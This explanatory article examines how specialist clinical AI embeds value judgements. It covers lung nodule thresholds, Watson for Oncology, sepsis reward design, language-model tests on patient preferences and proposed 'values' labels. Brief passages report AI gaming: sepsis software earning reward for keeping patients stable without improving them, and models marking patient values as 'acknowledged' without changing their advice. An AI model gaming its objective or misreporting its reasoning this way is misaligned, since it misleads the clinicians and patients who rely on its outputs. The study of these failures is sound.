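# Specialist AI in clinical decisions: when it should advise and when it should decide

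## Predictions, recommendations and decisions in clinical care

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that reads scans, estimates risks or proposes treatment for people under medical care. Much of it consists of specialist systems, which are built or used to pursue one defined clinical goal, such as finding cancer in a chest scan or estimating which patients will still be alive in 90 days. Doctors and patients usually also care about pain, time in hospital, cost and the people at home, and the hospital has other patients waiting for the same scanner. Anyone who brings a specialist system into care therefore has to decide how much weight to give its output and whether the system should inform a choice or make it.

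A lung nodule is a spot on a scan, no more than 3 centimetres across. About a quarter of all computed tomography (CT) scans of the chest show one, often by accident, and about 95% of nodules are harmless, according to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors. Finding the few cancers early is important because roughly 65% of people with early-stage lung cancer survive five years, against 10% of those with late-stage disease. Software can now find a nodule, measure it and estimate the chance that it is malignant.

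A prediction gives a likelihood but no advice, such as "This nodule has an 8% chance of being cancer." A recommendation names or ranks courses of action, such as "Take a biopsy." A decision commits people to doing something, such as "This patient will have the biopsy." The EU's AI Act lists the three separately in its definition of an AI system, which is based partly on outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (quoted in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*).

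In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) call "decision support", the usual label for clinical software, a misnomer because most such tools give doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own judgement.

### From a number to advice

An eight per cent risk of cancer from a well-calibrated model (one whose predicted risks match what happens) means that about eight in every 100 patients given that figure have cancer. Even when a model performs very well across a population, the uncertainty about a single patient's risk is often "uncomfortably large", according to *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025). The paper accepts that such a model can still be worth using, since decisions based on it may do good across the whole population.

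Even if the 8% is exactly right, doctors can't decide what to do from it alone. If they biopsy everyone with such a nodule, about 92 in every 100 undergo an invasive test for a harmless spot. If they wait, about eight in 100 have a cancer that has longer to grow. Anyone who goes from "8%" to "take a biopsy" has judged how bad each of those errors is, perhaps without noticing. That judgement implies a decision threshold, the probability above which a prediction leads to action. The threshold can be derived from the weights on the two errors with a simple calculation.

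The weight given to each kind of error can change the threshold considerably. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) examined ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In their data, a threshold of 31% misclassifies the fewest women, but minimising misclassifications treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. When they weighed the death and serious illness that follow each error, the threshold fell to 6%, though the model and its predictions stayed the same. At 31%, it catches 88% of the cancers and wrongly flags 15% of the women without cancer; at 6%, it catches 98% and wrongly flags 39%. A hospital cannot choose between these thresholds using data on tumours alone, because the choice also depends on how bad it judges each error to be.

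Professional bodies have already set the risk of cancer at which a lung nodule should be investigated further, but they disagree. Under the British Thoracic Society's rules, which *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* (Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues, 2026) applies, a solid nodule of 8 millimetres or more gets another CT scan after three months if the risk is below 10%. If the risk is 10% or higher, the patient has a PET-CT, a scan that shows how actively the tissue takes up sugar. The American College of Chest Physicians calls for functional imaging, such as PET, or a non-surgical biopsy when the risk is between 5% and 65%, according to the guideline summary in *Pulmonary nodules*. A nodule with an 8% risk would therefore get a repeat CT scan under the British rules, but functional imaging or a biopsy under the American ones.

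Fixed cut-offs also turn small technical differences into different advice. Jöbstl and colleagues ran the scans of 740 patients through three commercial nodule programs. Average nodule size did not differ significantly between the programs. Yet the British rules, which set the follow-up interval for small nodules by size, assigned a one-year follow-up to 14% of one program's nodules and about 5% of another's.

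Another difficulty is that a guideline usually has one threshold for everybody. American guidance on preventing breast cancer, for example, has recommended considering a preventive drug once a woman's five-year risk exceeds 1.66%. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, argue that the best threshold varies with the person's characteristics, and that researchers have too often treated prediction as a self-contained problem. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes the same criticism of clinical research and ties the threshold to the patient's welfare. A fixed threshold still has some merit. Wynants and colleagues point out that risk groups with advice attached help in emergency medicine, where there is little time to deliberate, but doctors and patients usually do have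 time to discuss a lung nodule.

### Two patients with the same scan

Two hypothetical patients are both 72, and each has a single solid nodule 10 millimetres across. Their scans are the same, and the software predicts an 8% chance of cancer for each. One is otherwise well, but lost a close friend to a lung cancer that doctors found too late, and dreads a missed cancer more than any test. The other is frail, with advanced heart failure, and dreads procedures after a long and bad stay in hospital.

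The software is correct to give both people the same risk estimate. The Brock model, which the British Thoracic Society uses to estimate nodule risk, is based on age, sex, family history of lung cancer, emphysema and several features of the nodules. It does not include a friend's death or heart failure. The differences between these two people therefore don't change the estimate, but nearly all of them matter to what each person should do next.

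A biopsy may be the wrong choice for the frail patient even if the nodule is malignant. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* cautions that invasive tests, or even frequent scans, may do more harm than good to people who are of advanced age, have a life-limiting illness or would decline cancer treatment. A needle through the chest wall can collapse a lung, which is serious for someone with heart failure.

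An early answer is valuable in itself to a patient who dreads a missed cancer, and the American guideline would support seeking one now. But acting on that fear requires some care, because most patients with nodules overestimate their risk of cancer, according to *Pulmonary nodule management* (2026), an editorial on putting patients before guidelines. This patient may fear a 50% risk when about 92 in 100 such nodules are harmless. If the patient understands this and still wants the biopsy, a doctor should take that preference seriously.

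### Decisions that turn on what the patient values

How to manage the nodule is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that the choice between medically reasonable options depends on what the patient values. *Effects of nurse-led shared decision-making support based on a decision aid* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that no single strategy is best for every patient with a nodule. Repeated scans avoid injury but may delay cancer treatment. Biopsy and surgery can settle the diagnosis sooner, but both risk complications, and surgery also risks overtreatment.

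Other decisions have a single reasonable option. *A review of decision support, risk communication and patient information tools* gives the example of repairing a fracture, where the benefit so clearly outweighs the harm that asking about the patient's values would add little or nothing. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* traces the distinction to the American health researcher John Wennberg, who separated "effective care", which patients should always receive when they need it, from preference-sensitive care.

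Wennberg's distinction grew out of an attempt to explain why, in the early 1980s, American regions differed widely in how often surgeons operated on men with an enlarged but non-cancerous prostate. According to *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*, local urologists held different beliefs about the operation's benefits and harms, and their patients mostly took their advice. Later studies found that the operation did ease urination, but caused far more incontinence and sexual problems than doctors had recognised. On average, patients' own preferences favoured fewer operations than surgeons were performing. The urologists' recommendations had reflected their own values rather than their patients', which can happen whether or not software is involved.

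The line between the two kinds of decision is not sharp. *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines?* points out that every decision could be called preference-sensitive, because a patient can always choose to do nothing. A competent adult may indeed refuse to have a fracture set, but hardly anyone does. A system that recommends setting it will therefore seldom impose a contested view, whereas one that recommends a biopsy at 8% may.

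### Objectives, wider interests and roles

A system's objective is the quantity its developers train or set it to maximise or predict, such as 90-day survival or, here, whether a nodule is malignant. Developers sometimes choose an objective for reasons other than its importance. Sokol and colleagues observe that much research focuses on narrow tasks, such as predicting death or length of stay in intensive care, mainly because the data exist and the results are easy to score.

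Wider interests are whatever matters to the decision but is missing from the objective, including the patient's other aims and the effects on family, other patients and the health service. Examples are the frail patient's fear of hospital and the biopsy slot that another patient could have used. These interests can conflict directly with the objective. *Prevalence and consequences of non-adherence to an evidence-based approach* notes that strategies that find the most cancers tend to produce more biopsies of harmless nodules. A programme that scores well on detection may therefore put more people through needless procedures.

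A system has an advisory role when it informs a person who can decide otherwise and has the time and standing to do so. It has a decisive role when its output settles what happens unless someone intervenes. The role depends on the arrangements around the system, and the type of output is a poor guide to it. When the nodule software shows "8%" to a lung specialist, who discusses it with the patient, its role is advisory. If the hospital connects the same software to its booking system, so that every nodule below 10% automatically gets a scan in three months and a standard letter, its role becomes decisive, even though it still produces only a prediction. Whoever set the 10% threshold made the value judgement for every patient at once. Some cases fall in between: if a junior doctor has four minutes per patient and must justify every departure from the software in writing, the software is formally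 advisory but in practice closer to decisive.

### Why general-purpose language models belong here

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are built for general use, but one serves as a specialist system when a doctor or patient asks it whether to biopsy a nodule. It tends to go straight to a recommendation, which already includes a judgment about whether the benefits of a biopsy outweigh the harms. A risk calculator returns only a number, so someone else has to make that judgment.

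Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tried to measure how language models and physicians weigh competing values. They presented each of 50 clinical dilemmas ten times to each of 12 language models and once to each of 25 physicians in the United States. Every case offered two medically reasonable recommendations that served different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of the models' replies still recommended one of the options.

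The researchers used the pattern of choices to estimate how much weight each model and physician gave to four principles of medical ethics. The physician panel gave about 44% of the weight to autonomy, meaning respect for the patient's own wishes. Four of the models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave it between 6% and 13%. The other eight fell within the range of the individual physicians. These percentages are less reliable than the finding on consistency, because they depend on labels for which principles each option serves. When other physicians redid the labels, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the 12 models, although mostly the same models remained furthest from the physicians.

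A hospital that installs one model exposes all its patients to the same leaning. This may do more harm than one opinionated doctor, whose patients can seek a second opinion from another doctor.

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, looked at what models recommend when the case description states no patient preference. On a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. The study is a pilot, as it used only two cases and the models scored their own answers. Still, any recommendation has to be more or less aggressive, and when nobody mentions the patient's values, it reflects the model's default. If a doctor enters the scan and the 8% but leaves out the fear and the frailty, both invented patients will probably get the same advice.

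The tasks involved in giving such a system its role come in a fairly natural order. The first is to find out what the system optimises and what that leaves out. The missing interests, both the patient's and other people's, then have to go back into the decision. It makes sense to choose between an advisory and a decisive role only after that. The consultation comes next, where clinician and patient compare the options together (shared decision-making), followed by the question of what to do when the clinician and the system disagree. Law and institutional rules limit who may decide. The last task is to check the chosen role against the evidence.

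## Finding out what a system optimises and what it leaves out

A system's objective can be hard to find because it is spread across the training data, a few lines of code and a default setting, and the product's name usually suggests something broader. A hospital might buy "sepsis treatment support" without learning that the developers trained it only to reduce deaths within 90 days. Until the hospital knows that, it can't tell its doctors which other considerations they have to weigh themselves.

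*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to clinical AI for doctors, gives seven questions to ask before trusting a tool. One is what the model predicted and how its developers defined the label. The guide comments that "the target is half the story". Much of the rest is the rule for ranking treatments, the threshold, the time horizon and the source of the data. An audit can start with the label and then check these in order.

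### What to ask the developer

The outcome label is the "right answer" that developers attach to each past case so that the system can learn from it. In a nodule program, the label "cancer" might come from a biopsy, from growth over two years of scans, or from a radiologist's opinion. If it comes from opinion, the program learns to predict what radiologists think, which may be useful but is not the same as predicting cancer. A survival label such as "alive at discharge" counts a patient who moves to a hospice and dies the next day as a success. The hospital should ask which event counted, who recorded it and how many cases never got a confirmed answer. "It predicts deterioration" is a bad reply, since deterioration could mean death, a move to intensive care or a fall in blood pressure. *From Algorithm to Bedside* rejects the same phrase because it doesn't tell anyone what to do differently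 when the alert appears.

A system that proposes treatments needs a rule for preferring one to another. In reinforcement learning, where software learns from numerical rewards which actions tend to end well, that rule is the reward. In a program that ranks treatments, it is the score that sorts the list. The developer should be able to write down the rule with its weights and apply it to a case, showing, for example, whether a treatment's score falls if it means six more weeks in hospital. If nothing in the rule or the training data reflects time in hospital, the ranking can't reflect it either. A developer who says only that the system finds the best treatment hasn't explained what "best" means. Saying that the model learned it from the data isn't much better, since somebody decided what to reward.

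Many products turn a probability into a coloured flag or an alert, which requires a decision threshold. The hospital should ask at what probability the flag appears, who chose that threshold, whether anyone can change it and whether doctors can still see the underlying probability. A threshold chosen for the highest accuracy treats false alarms and missed cases as equally bad, as in the ovarian tumour example. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, quoted by Stanford HAI, wants clinical AI to be flexible to "the patient's personal perspectives on risk", but a fixed flag applies the same threshold to every patient.

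Building the threshold in can still be reasonable. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a theoretical study, compares two designs. In the first, the model learns accurate probabilities, and users then decide how much weight to give each kind of error. The same model can still be used if the aims change, but this design only works if users apply the right decision rule. In the second, developers put the weights into the training, so the software does the threshold calculation. This can be better when users are short of time or attention. A developer who says "emergency staff have 30 seconds, so we fixed the threshold with them, and here are the weights" has given a good answer.

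The time horizon is easy to overlook because it often looks like a technical detail. Lung surgery carries most of its risk in the first weeks and gives most of its benefit years later, so a system that counts only deaths within 30 days would make surgery look bad for nearly everybody. It would also make a treatment that helps at once but does its damage slowly look better than it is. It helps to ask when the system starts and stops counting outcomes, why it stops then, and how the developers handled patients who dropped out of follow-up. Developers often answer that the end point was the date in the database, which shows that nobody chose the horizon for a clinical reason.

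The last part of the audit concerns the people whose choices supplied the data. Treatment records show what particular doctors did in particular hospitals, under a particular payment system, perhaps after a patient refused something and nobody recorded the refusal. They also reflect institutional incentives, pressure of work and an incomplete understanding of what patients wanted. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* (2026) therefore argues that training on more records, which some developers hope will improve matters, may reproduce those patterns. For this part of the audit, a developer needs to report which hospitals and years the data came from, how those hospitals were paid, who labelled the cases and whether anyone recorded the patients' wishes, rather than the number of records.

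An auditor can find out what a system leaves out by listing what patients care about and checking whether any input could record each item. This is quick for a nodule calculator, which has no field for a patient's fear of hospitals. A chatbot accepts anything the user types, so the auditor has to test whether the information changes its advice.

### Watson for Oncology and the hidden ranking

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to rank treatment options for people with cancer. Hospitals in several countries tried it in the 2010s. IBM sold its Watson Health data business in 2022 and the system is no longer in use, but the debate it provoked applies to any program that ranks treatments.

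McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that such a system threatens shared decision-making if its value judgements are "fixed and covert". They are fixed if the same values determine the ranking for every patient. If the system ranks treatments by length of survival, for example, a patient who would give up some months of life for milder side effects finds the treatment they want near the bottom. They are covert because a ranked list doesn't look like a value judgement, so doctor and patient may both take it for a calculation. McDougall feared a return to paternalism, with the computer instead of the doctor deciding what is best for the patient, and proposed "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to each patient's own goals and might prompt patients to think about them.

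Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, replied in the same journal that the argument confused advice with decisions, because Watson offered advice based on evidence and the doctor and patient could still choose according to the patient's values. He also thought McDougall had overlooked how machine learning might make care more personal by using more data about each patient. McDougall (2019) answered in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that the argument had never been "technoapocalyptic", and that systems like Watson bring risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

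Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, used the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy to distinguish two ways Watson may affect patients. The way it presents its results may affect decisional autonomy, roughly a person's ability to reach a decision that is really their own. The way it produces its knowledge may affect practical autonomy, which is about being able to act on that decision. A ranking could nudge a patient towards the top option, and a patient may never get the chance to choose a treatment missing from the list. Debrabander and Mertes suggested measuring the effect by value-congruence, which is used in research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people weigh their options. Researchers can ask patients what they value and then check whether the treatment they chose fits. Debrabander and Mertes collected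 no data of their own.

Di Nucci was right that a ranked list decides nothing by itself. But advice leaves people free only if they can see what it is based on and have time to depart from it, and they can't see what a list is based on if the ranking rule is hidden. So McDougall's complaint about hidden values still holds. The complaint about fixed values is weaker, because a doctor who knows the basis of a fixed ranking can correct for it. If everyone knows that a list sorts by survival, a patient who cares more about side effects can start reading from a different place. None of the three positions settles whether Watson in fact pushed patients away from their values. That is an empirical question, and value-congruence would be a sensible way to study it.

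McDougall also describes the proposed solution in less detail than the problem. McDougall left open how a value-flexible system would work in a real clinic and whether it would solve the known problems of shared decision-making or have the same ones.

Watson's trials also show why an audit should examine the source of the data. IBM promoted the system partly by citing concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched that of a hospital's own specialists. One hospital group in India reported about 90% agreement for breast cancer. When oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried it on 31 invented patients in 2017, only about a third of the advice matched local practice, another third was close and the rest was quite different. The Danish doctors blamed its reliance on American guidelines and American studies, some of which they considered biased. High agreement would have been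 weak evidence of good advice, because a system and a hospital can share the same mistaken habits. An auditor told that a system agrees with experts 90% of the time should ask which experts they were and whether their patients did well.

### Sepsis treatment and the choice of reward

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best dose of each is often uncertain. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described the "AI Clinician" in *Nature Medicine*. This reinforcement learning system learned dosing from records of past intensive care patients.

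The system divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step it used 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and blood test results, to place the patient in one of 750 groups, called states. It could then choose among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The reward was zero until the end, when it was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The system used thousands of stays to estimate which action in each state led to the highest expected reward.

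This objective fits in one sentence, so it and its omissions are unusually easy to audit. The system receives +100 whether a patient walks home after a week or leaves after two months, on dialysis and unable to live alone. Vasopressors can severely reduce blood flow to the fingers, toes and gut, but the resulting injury doesn't lower the system's reward unless the patient dies.

Software also learns poorly from a single reward at the end. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, point out that a robust patient may survive bad treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. Software that learns only from who lived may credit or blame doses that made no difference, which they call "superstitious learning". They therefore took death out of the reward and used it to check whether the reward was any good.

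Their reward has two parts, and a language model wrote the code for both. The first is a health score based on how close the patient's measurements are to normal, with old measurements counting for less. The system earns reward when this score rises. The second part subtracts a penalty for the intensity of treatment. In simplified form:

reward = rise in health score − λ × treatment intensity

Suppose two treatments both raise the health score by 0.10, but one has an intensity of 0.2 and the other 0.6. If λ is zero, they tie. If λ is 0.1, the gentler one is rated 0.08 and the harsher one 0.04. λ therefore sets how much extra recovery is needed to justify more intense treatment, and an auditor should ask who chose it and whether any patient had a say.

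When the researchers compared rewards, they also found that some earlier systems gave points at every step for stable measurements, so software could collect points by keeping a patient safe without making them better. Xu and colleagues avoid this by rewarding only improvement and by making the health score count for less as the stay goes on. This favours quick recovery, which most patients want, but it might count against a patient who needs to recover slowly.

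When they rebuilt the ±100 reward for comparison, they also counted deaths before discharge from intensive care instead of deaths within 90 days. They argued that software should be rewarded or penalised only for what it can control, and that penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge might teach it that stabilising and discharging people is a mistake. That makes sense for training, but a death on day 60 matters as much to the patient's family as one on day 6, so whoever evaluates the system still has to look at later outcomes.

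The evidence that the new reward leads to better treatment is weak so far, and all of it comes from old records. In sepsis, the policy trained on the new reward (the learned rule for choosing doses) matched what doctors had done for surviving patients in 27.7% of steps, against 25.4% for the policy trained only on survival. The gap was much larger in an estimate of the reward each would have received on past patients, which was −12.4 for the new policy, −45.3 for the survival-only policy and −54.5 for the doctors. But another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the rewards used in that estimate, so it mainly shows which policy chooses treatment that a language model would score highly.

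Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to learn the objective from what doctors write. They gave a language model the discharge summaries from 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital and had it score each stay from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 were for patients who died, 3 meant survival with a poor outcome, and 5 meant a good recovery. They then paired stays with different scores and trained a reward function to give the better stay in each pair the higher total reward. The formula converts the difference in total reward into the probability that a stay is the better one, which is 50% when the totals are equal and 73% for a stay that leads by one point. Pairs counted for more in training when the gap in scores was larger or the summaries were more relevant to sepsis.

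The resulting reward reflected more than survival. Its correlation with the number of days patients spent alive and off organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a reward based on mortality alone. It also penalised heavy use of vasopressors more strongly. To test the policy, Tan and colleagues examined how patients' outcomes varied with the difference between their doctors' dosing and the policy's. For each standard deviation of extra difference, the odds of dying in hospital were about 1.6 times as high, almost the same as with a policy trained on mortality. Patients whose dosing differed more from the policy's also had fewer days off organ support, and that link was stronger than for any of the other rewards. The pattern was weaker but still present among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

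These findings are associations, as the researchers say. Doctors may depart from a typical dose because a patient is unusually ill, and statistical adjustment for severity may not fully account for this.

The five-point scale also contains value judgements. It ranks all survivors, even those whose course was "near-terminal", above everyone who died. It gives the lowest score to a death after rapid decline that doctors might have prevented, and the second lowest to a death after a long, largely irreversible illness. That order is reasonable for grading treatment, but many people would rather die quickly than after weeks of failing organs. Three clinicians who scored 150 of the summaries agreed with the language model about as well as they agreed with each other. This shows that the model applied the scale as clinicians do, but not whether patients would accept the scale. No patient wrote any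 of the summaries. An auditor offered a system with a "learned" objective should ask to see the scoring instructions, because they now contain much of the value judgement.

### Testing a language model's response to values

Developers train a general-purpose language model to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Neither step specifies how to weigh months of life against side effects, and no line of code does either. The practical alternative to inspecting the code is to keep the medical facts the same, change what the patient wants and see whether the recommendation changes.

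Basu did this with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The two cases came from notes on patients covered by Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had one version with no stated preference and 12 that each included a sentence in the patient's voice. These sentences gave opposing preferences on six topics. For example, in one version the patient wanted the safest option even if it helped less, and in another the patient would accept higher risks for a chance of a better result. Testing all 13 versions of both cases on the four models made 104 trials.

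Each model had to return a recommendation, a 1-to-5 score for how aggressive the recommendation was, and a true-or-false entry for whether the model had acknowledged the patient's values. The entry was "true" in every usable reply to a stated preference. But the instructions had told the models to integrate any preferences into their reasoning, and a model could enter "true" without changing its advice.

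The aggressiveness scores moved much less. For eight of the 12 preferences, Basu had set out in advance which way the scores should move. For example, they should go down for a patient who wants the safest option.

| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average shift, in points | Share of the four-point maximum | Moved the expected way, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 16% | 6 |
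| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 18% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 27% | 8 |

The average shift ranged from 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. Basu describes the same shifts as "3% to 7%" of the maximum, which does not fit the study's own index. The index already divides each shift by four, and dividing by four again gives the lower figures.

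Even the corrected percentages make the models look somewhat less responsive than they were. A model that starts at 3 can move by at most two points in either direction, so DeepSeek-R1's average movement of 1.1 was over half the maximum possible. The averages also include four statements, about autonomy and the burden of treatment, that Basu did not expect to change aggressiveness. Statements about risk moved the scores by about 1.2 points, and those about quality versus length of life by about 1.1. However, the index also counts movement in the wrong direction as responsiveness.

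It is also unclear how far the scores should have moved, because no clinicians judged the recommendations, and a person with chest discomfort may need much the same tests whatever they feel about cost or natural remedies. The most reliable finding is that a model's report of having considered the patient's values is poor evidence that those values changed its advice.

Basu also tested six changes to the instructions, using only GPT-5.2 and the chest discomfort case. With the original instructions, four of eight preferences moved the advice in the expected direction. This rose to five when the model had to either score each option against several criteria or state its own default leanings first. Making it list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift. None of the differences was statistically significant. One of the six changes had little chance of working,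 because Basu had the model criticise the first recommendation in a second prompt but never used the criticism to revise it.

A pilot with two cases and self-scored answers is too limited to rank products. It also ran each version only once and dropped four of the 104 replies because the software could not read them. Newer models have since replaced the four it tested. A hospital would do better to copy the method. It could take 20 or so of its own cases, vary the patient's wishes, and have clinicians judge the advice without knowing which version they are reading. It should keep the results separate by specialty, because GPT-5.2's default score was 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case. The test should also distinguish responding to the patient's values from giving in to pressure.

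Doctors are not a perfect standard here. *Unlikely Storyteller* (2026), a comparison of medical advice from clinicians and AI, found that clinicians took the patient's preferences into account in 15% of their replies. AI did so in about 21% of replies without special instructions, and in 54% when prompted to write in a more personal, narrative way. Instructions can evidently make a large difference to how often AI considers preferences. However, these percentages measure only whether replies used preferences, not how well they used them.

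Weinstein and Gurel (2026) make a stronger claim in *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer*, a newspaper commentary published in July. They describe a retired teacher whose symptom checker flagged an abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. The teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those aims better. Weinstein and Gurel say they have studied systems trained to optimise medical outcomes but "blind to human values", though they name no study. The probable source is Gurel and Weinstein's April 2026 preprint on moving from "β-blind" to "β-aware" AI, in which β stands for the effect of patient choice and α for the effect of treatment.

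The commentary gives no methods or results, so it is the informed opinion of a surgeon who also works for Microsoft, a developer of AI systems. "Blind" fairly describes a risk calculator, or a symptom checker that never asks about grandchildren. It is too strong for a language model that has been told what the patient wants, since all four of Basu's models changed their answers at least a little. The commentary suggests that patients ask "Best for whom?" about any recommendation, which is a good question for the developer as well.

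### Labels for a model's values

Most hospitals will never run such tests themselves. In 2026 Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School and colleagues proposed in *NEJM AI* that clinical AI should carry a "Values In the Model" label, like the nutrition label on food. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, the label is meant to show whether a tool favours, for example, saving costs, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment.

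Two AI systems can give different but medically defensible advice. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* retells an example in which a 60-year-old man has low back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service recommends an MRI scan to rule out something rare but serious. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. Neither recommendation comes with a warning that money may have influenced it.

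The developer would supply part of the label, stating whether the system had a deliberate viewpoint, such as maximising a hospital's fees, and whether training had pushed it towards recommending more procedures. The rest would come from tests on a large library of vignettes, short clinical cases written so that values conflict. In one, doctors must decide whether to place a feeding tube against the will of a young woman who is in hospital with heart complications of anorexia and refuses food supplements. Among clinicians, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. The answers of fourteen language models also varied, from forced feeding to watchful waiting.

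Since many of these cases have no correct answer, the library would record how patients, clinicians, insurers, public health experts and other groups resolve them. A system's label could then show, for example, that its choices usually match those of most insurers but often differ from those of most patients. It would also separate allocative decisions, which concern money or the use of services, from decisions made on behalf of one patient. This information could help a hospital choose between two products.

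The labels would need regular upkeep. Popular test cases tend to end up in the training data of later models, which can then do well on them without behaving any differently in practice, so the library would need new cases. The proposal also relies on logs of what systems do in real care. A label earned under one set of instructions may not hold under another, because a model instructed to serve an insurer, for example, may give more weight to cutting costs.

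Some models may not have a stable leaning to report. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes an earlier test in which Kohane compared his own choices between patients with those of three language models. Agreement fell when the cases were ambiguous, and GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself when asked the same question again. Those models are old, but a label should still state how often a system repeats its answer, because an average can hide that a model sometimes recommends surgery and sometimes recommends waiting for the same case.

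A label describes how a system tends to behave across many cases and groups, but an individual patient may disagree with the majority of any group. Suppose the label on a hospital's language model shows that it tends to recommend early biopsy and that its advice on cancer cases matches what most patients want. The doctor of the frail 72-year-old with heart failure then knows which way the advice is likely to err, but still has to ask whether this patient wants the biopsy. A label that reports only default tendencies would also leave out how much the advice changes once the patient has answered, which Basu measured.

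## Adding the patient's and other people's interests

A doctor who knows that a system ignores a patient's fear of hospital can account for that fear by adjusting the treatment threshold, which is the predicted probability of disease above which the doctor treats. In 1975 two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a rule for setting this threshold from the harm of treating someone healthy and the benefit of treating someone ill.

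### Working out a patient's threshold

Call the probability of cancer p. H is the harm of acting on a healthy person, which for a lung nodule means how much worse off someone with a harmless spot is for having had a biopsy. B is the benefit of acting on a sick person, or how much better off someone with cancer is for having the biopsy now instead of waiting. A biopsy brings the benefit with probability p and the harm with probability 1 − p, so it is worth doing when

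p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so nobody has to measure either in absolute units.

The two 72-year-olds have nodules with the same predicted risk of 8%. If the one who lost a friend to lung cancer thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, then H = 1 and B = 19, and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The predicted risk is above that, so this patient should have the biopsy. If the frail patient thinks a missed cancer is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%, so this patient should wait.

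The answers are the same if we count 100 such patients, eight of whom have cancer. At 19 to 1, finding eight cancers is worth 152 needless biopsies, more than the 92 that testing everyone would cause. At 9 to 1, it is worth only 72, which is fewer than 92.

Guidelines also imply ratios of this kind, though they rarely state them. The British cut-off of 10% for investigating a nodule further implies a ratio of 9, and the American cut-off of 5% implies 19. These ratios differ about as much as the two patients' ratios do, although the tests that follow are not quite the same in the two countries.

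Waiting, for this nodule, means another scan in three months, which would probably show a growing cancer. B is therefore the benefit of finding the cancer three months sooner, and a patient who imagines that it would otherwise never be found will set B too high. B and H depend on medical facts as well as the patient's preferences. Heart failure makes a collapsed lung more dangerous, which raises H for the frail patient, and it may rule out surgery, which lowers B. If this patient would refuse every cancer treatment, B falls almost to zero and the threshold rises towards 100%. The doctor has to explain these facts before the patient can weigh them.

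### The argument against built-in thresholds

The philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the biomedical engineer Abhinav Jha argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 that developers should not build a single threshold into diagnostic AI. Their example was breast screening, where several AI systems score the likelihood of cancer and somebody has to choose the score at which a woman is called back for more tests. Women reasonably disagree about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed cancer, so a programmer who sets one threshold for all of them ignores the values of the people who bear the consequences.

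Birch and colleagues supported two alternatives. In one, the software shows the probability, and the clinician makes a recommendation that fits the patient's values and attitude to risk. In the other, the patient fills in a questionnaire before screening, the software uses the answers to tailor its recommendation, and a clinician can still overturn it. They also surveyed American patient advocacy groups. Most respondents disliked the idea of a person or program hiding the uncertainty about their scan, or handling it without considering their preferences. People who join such groups may care more about this than other patients.

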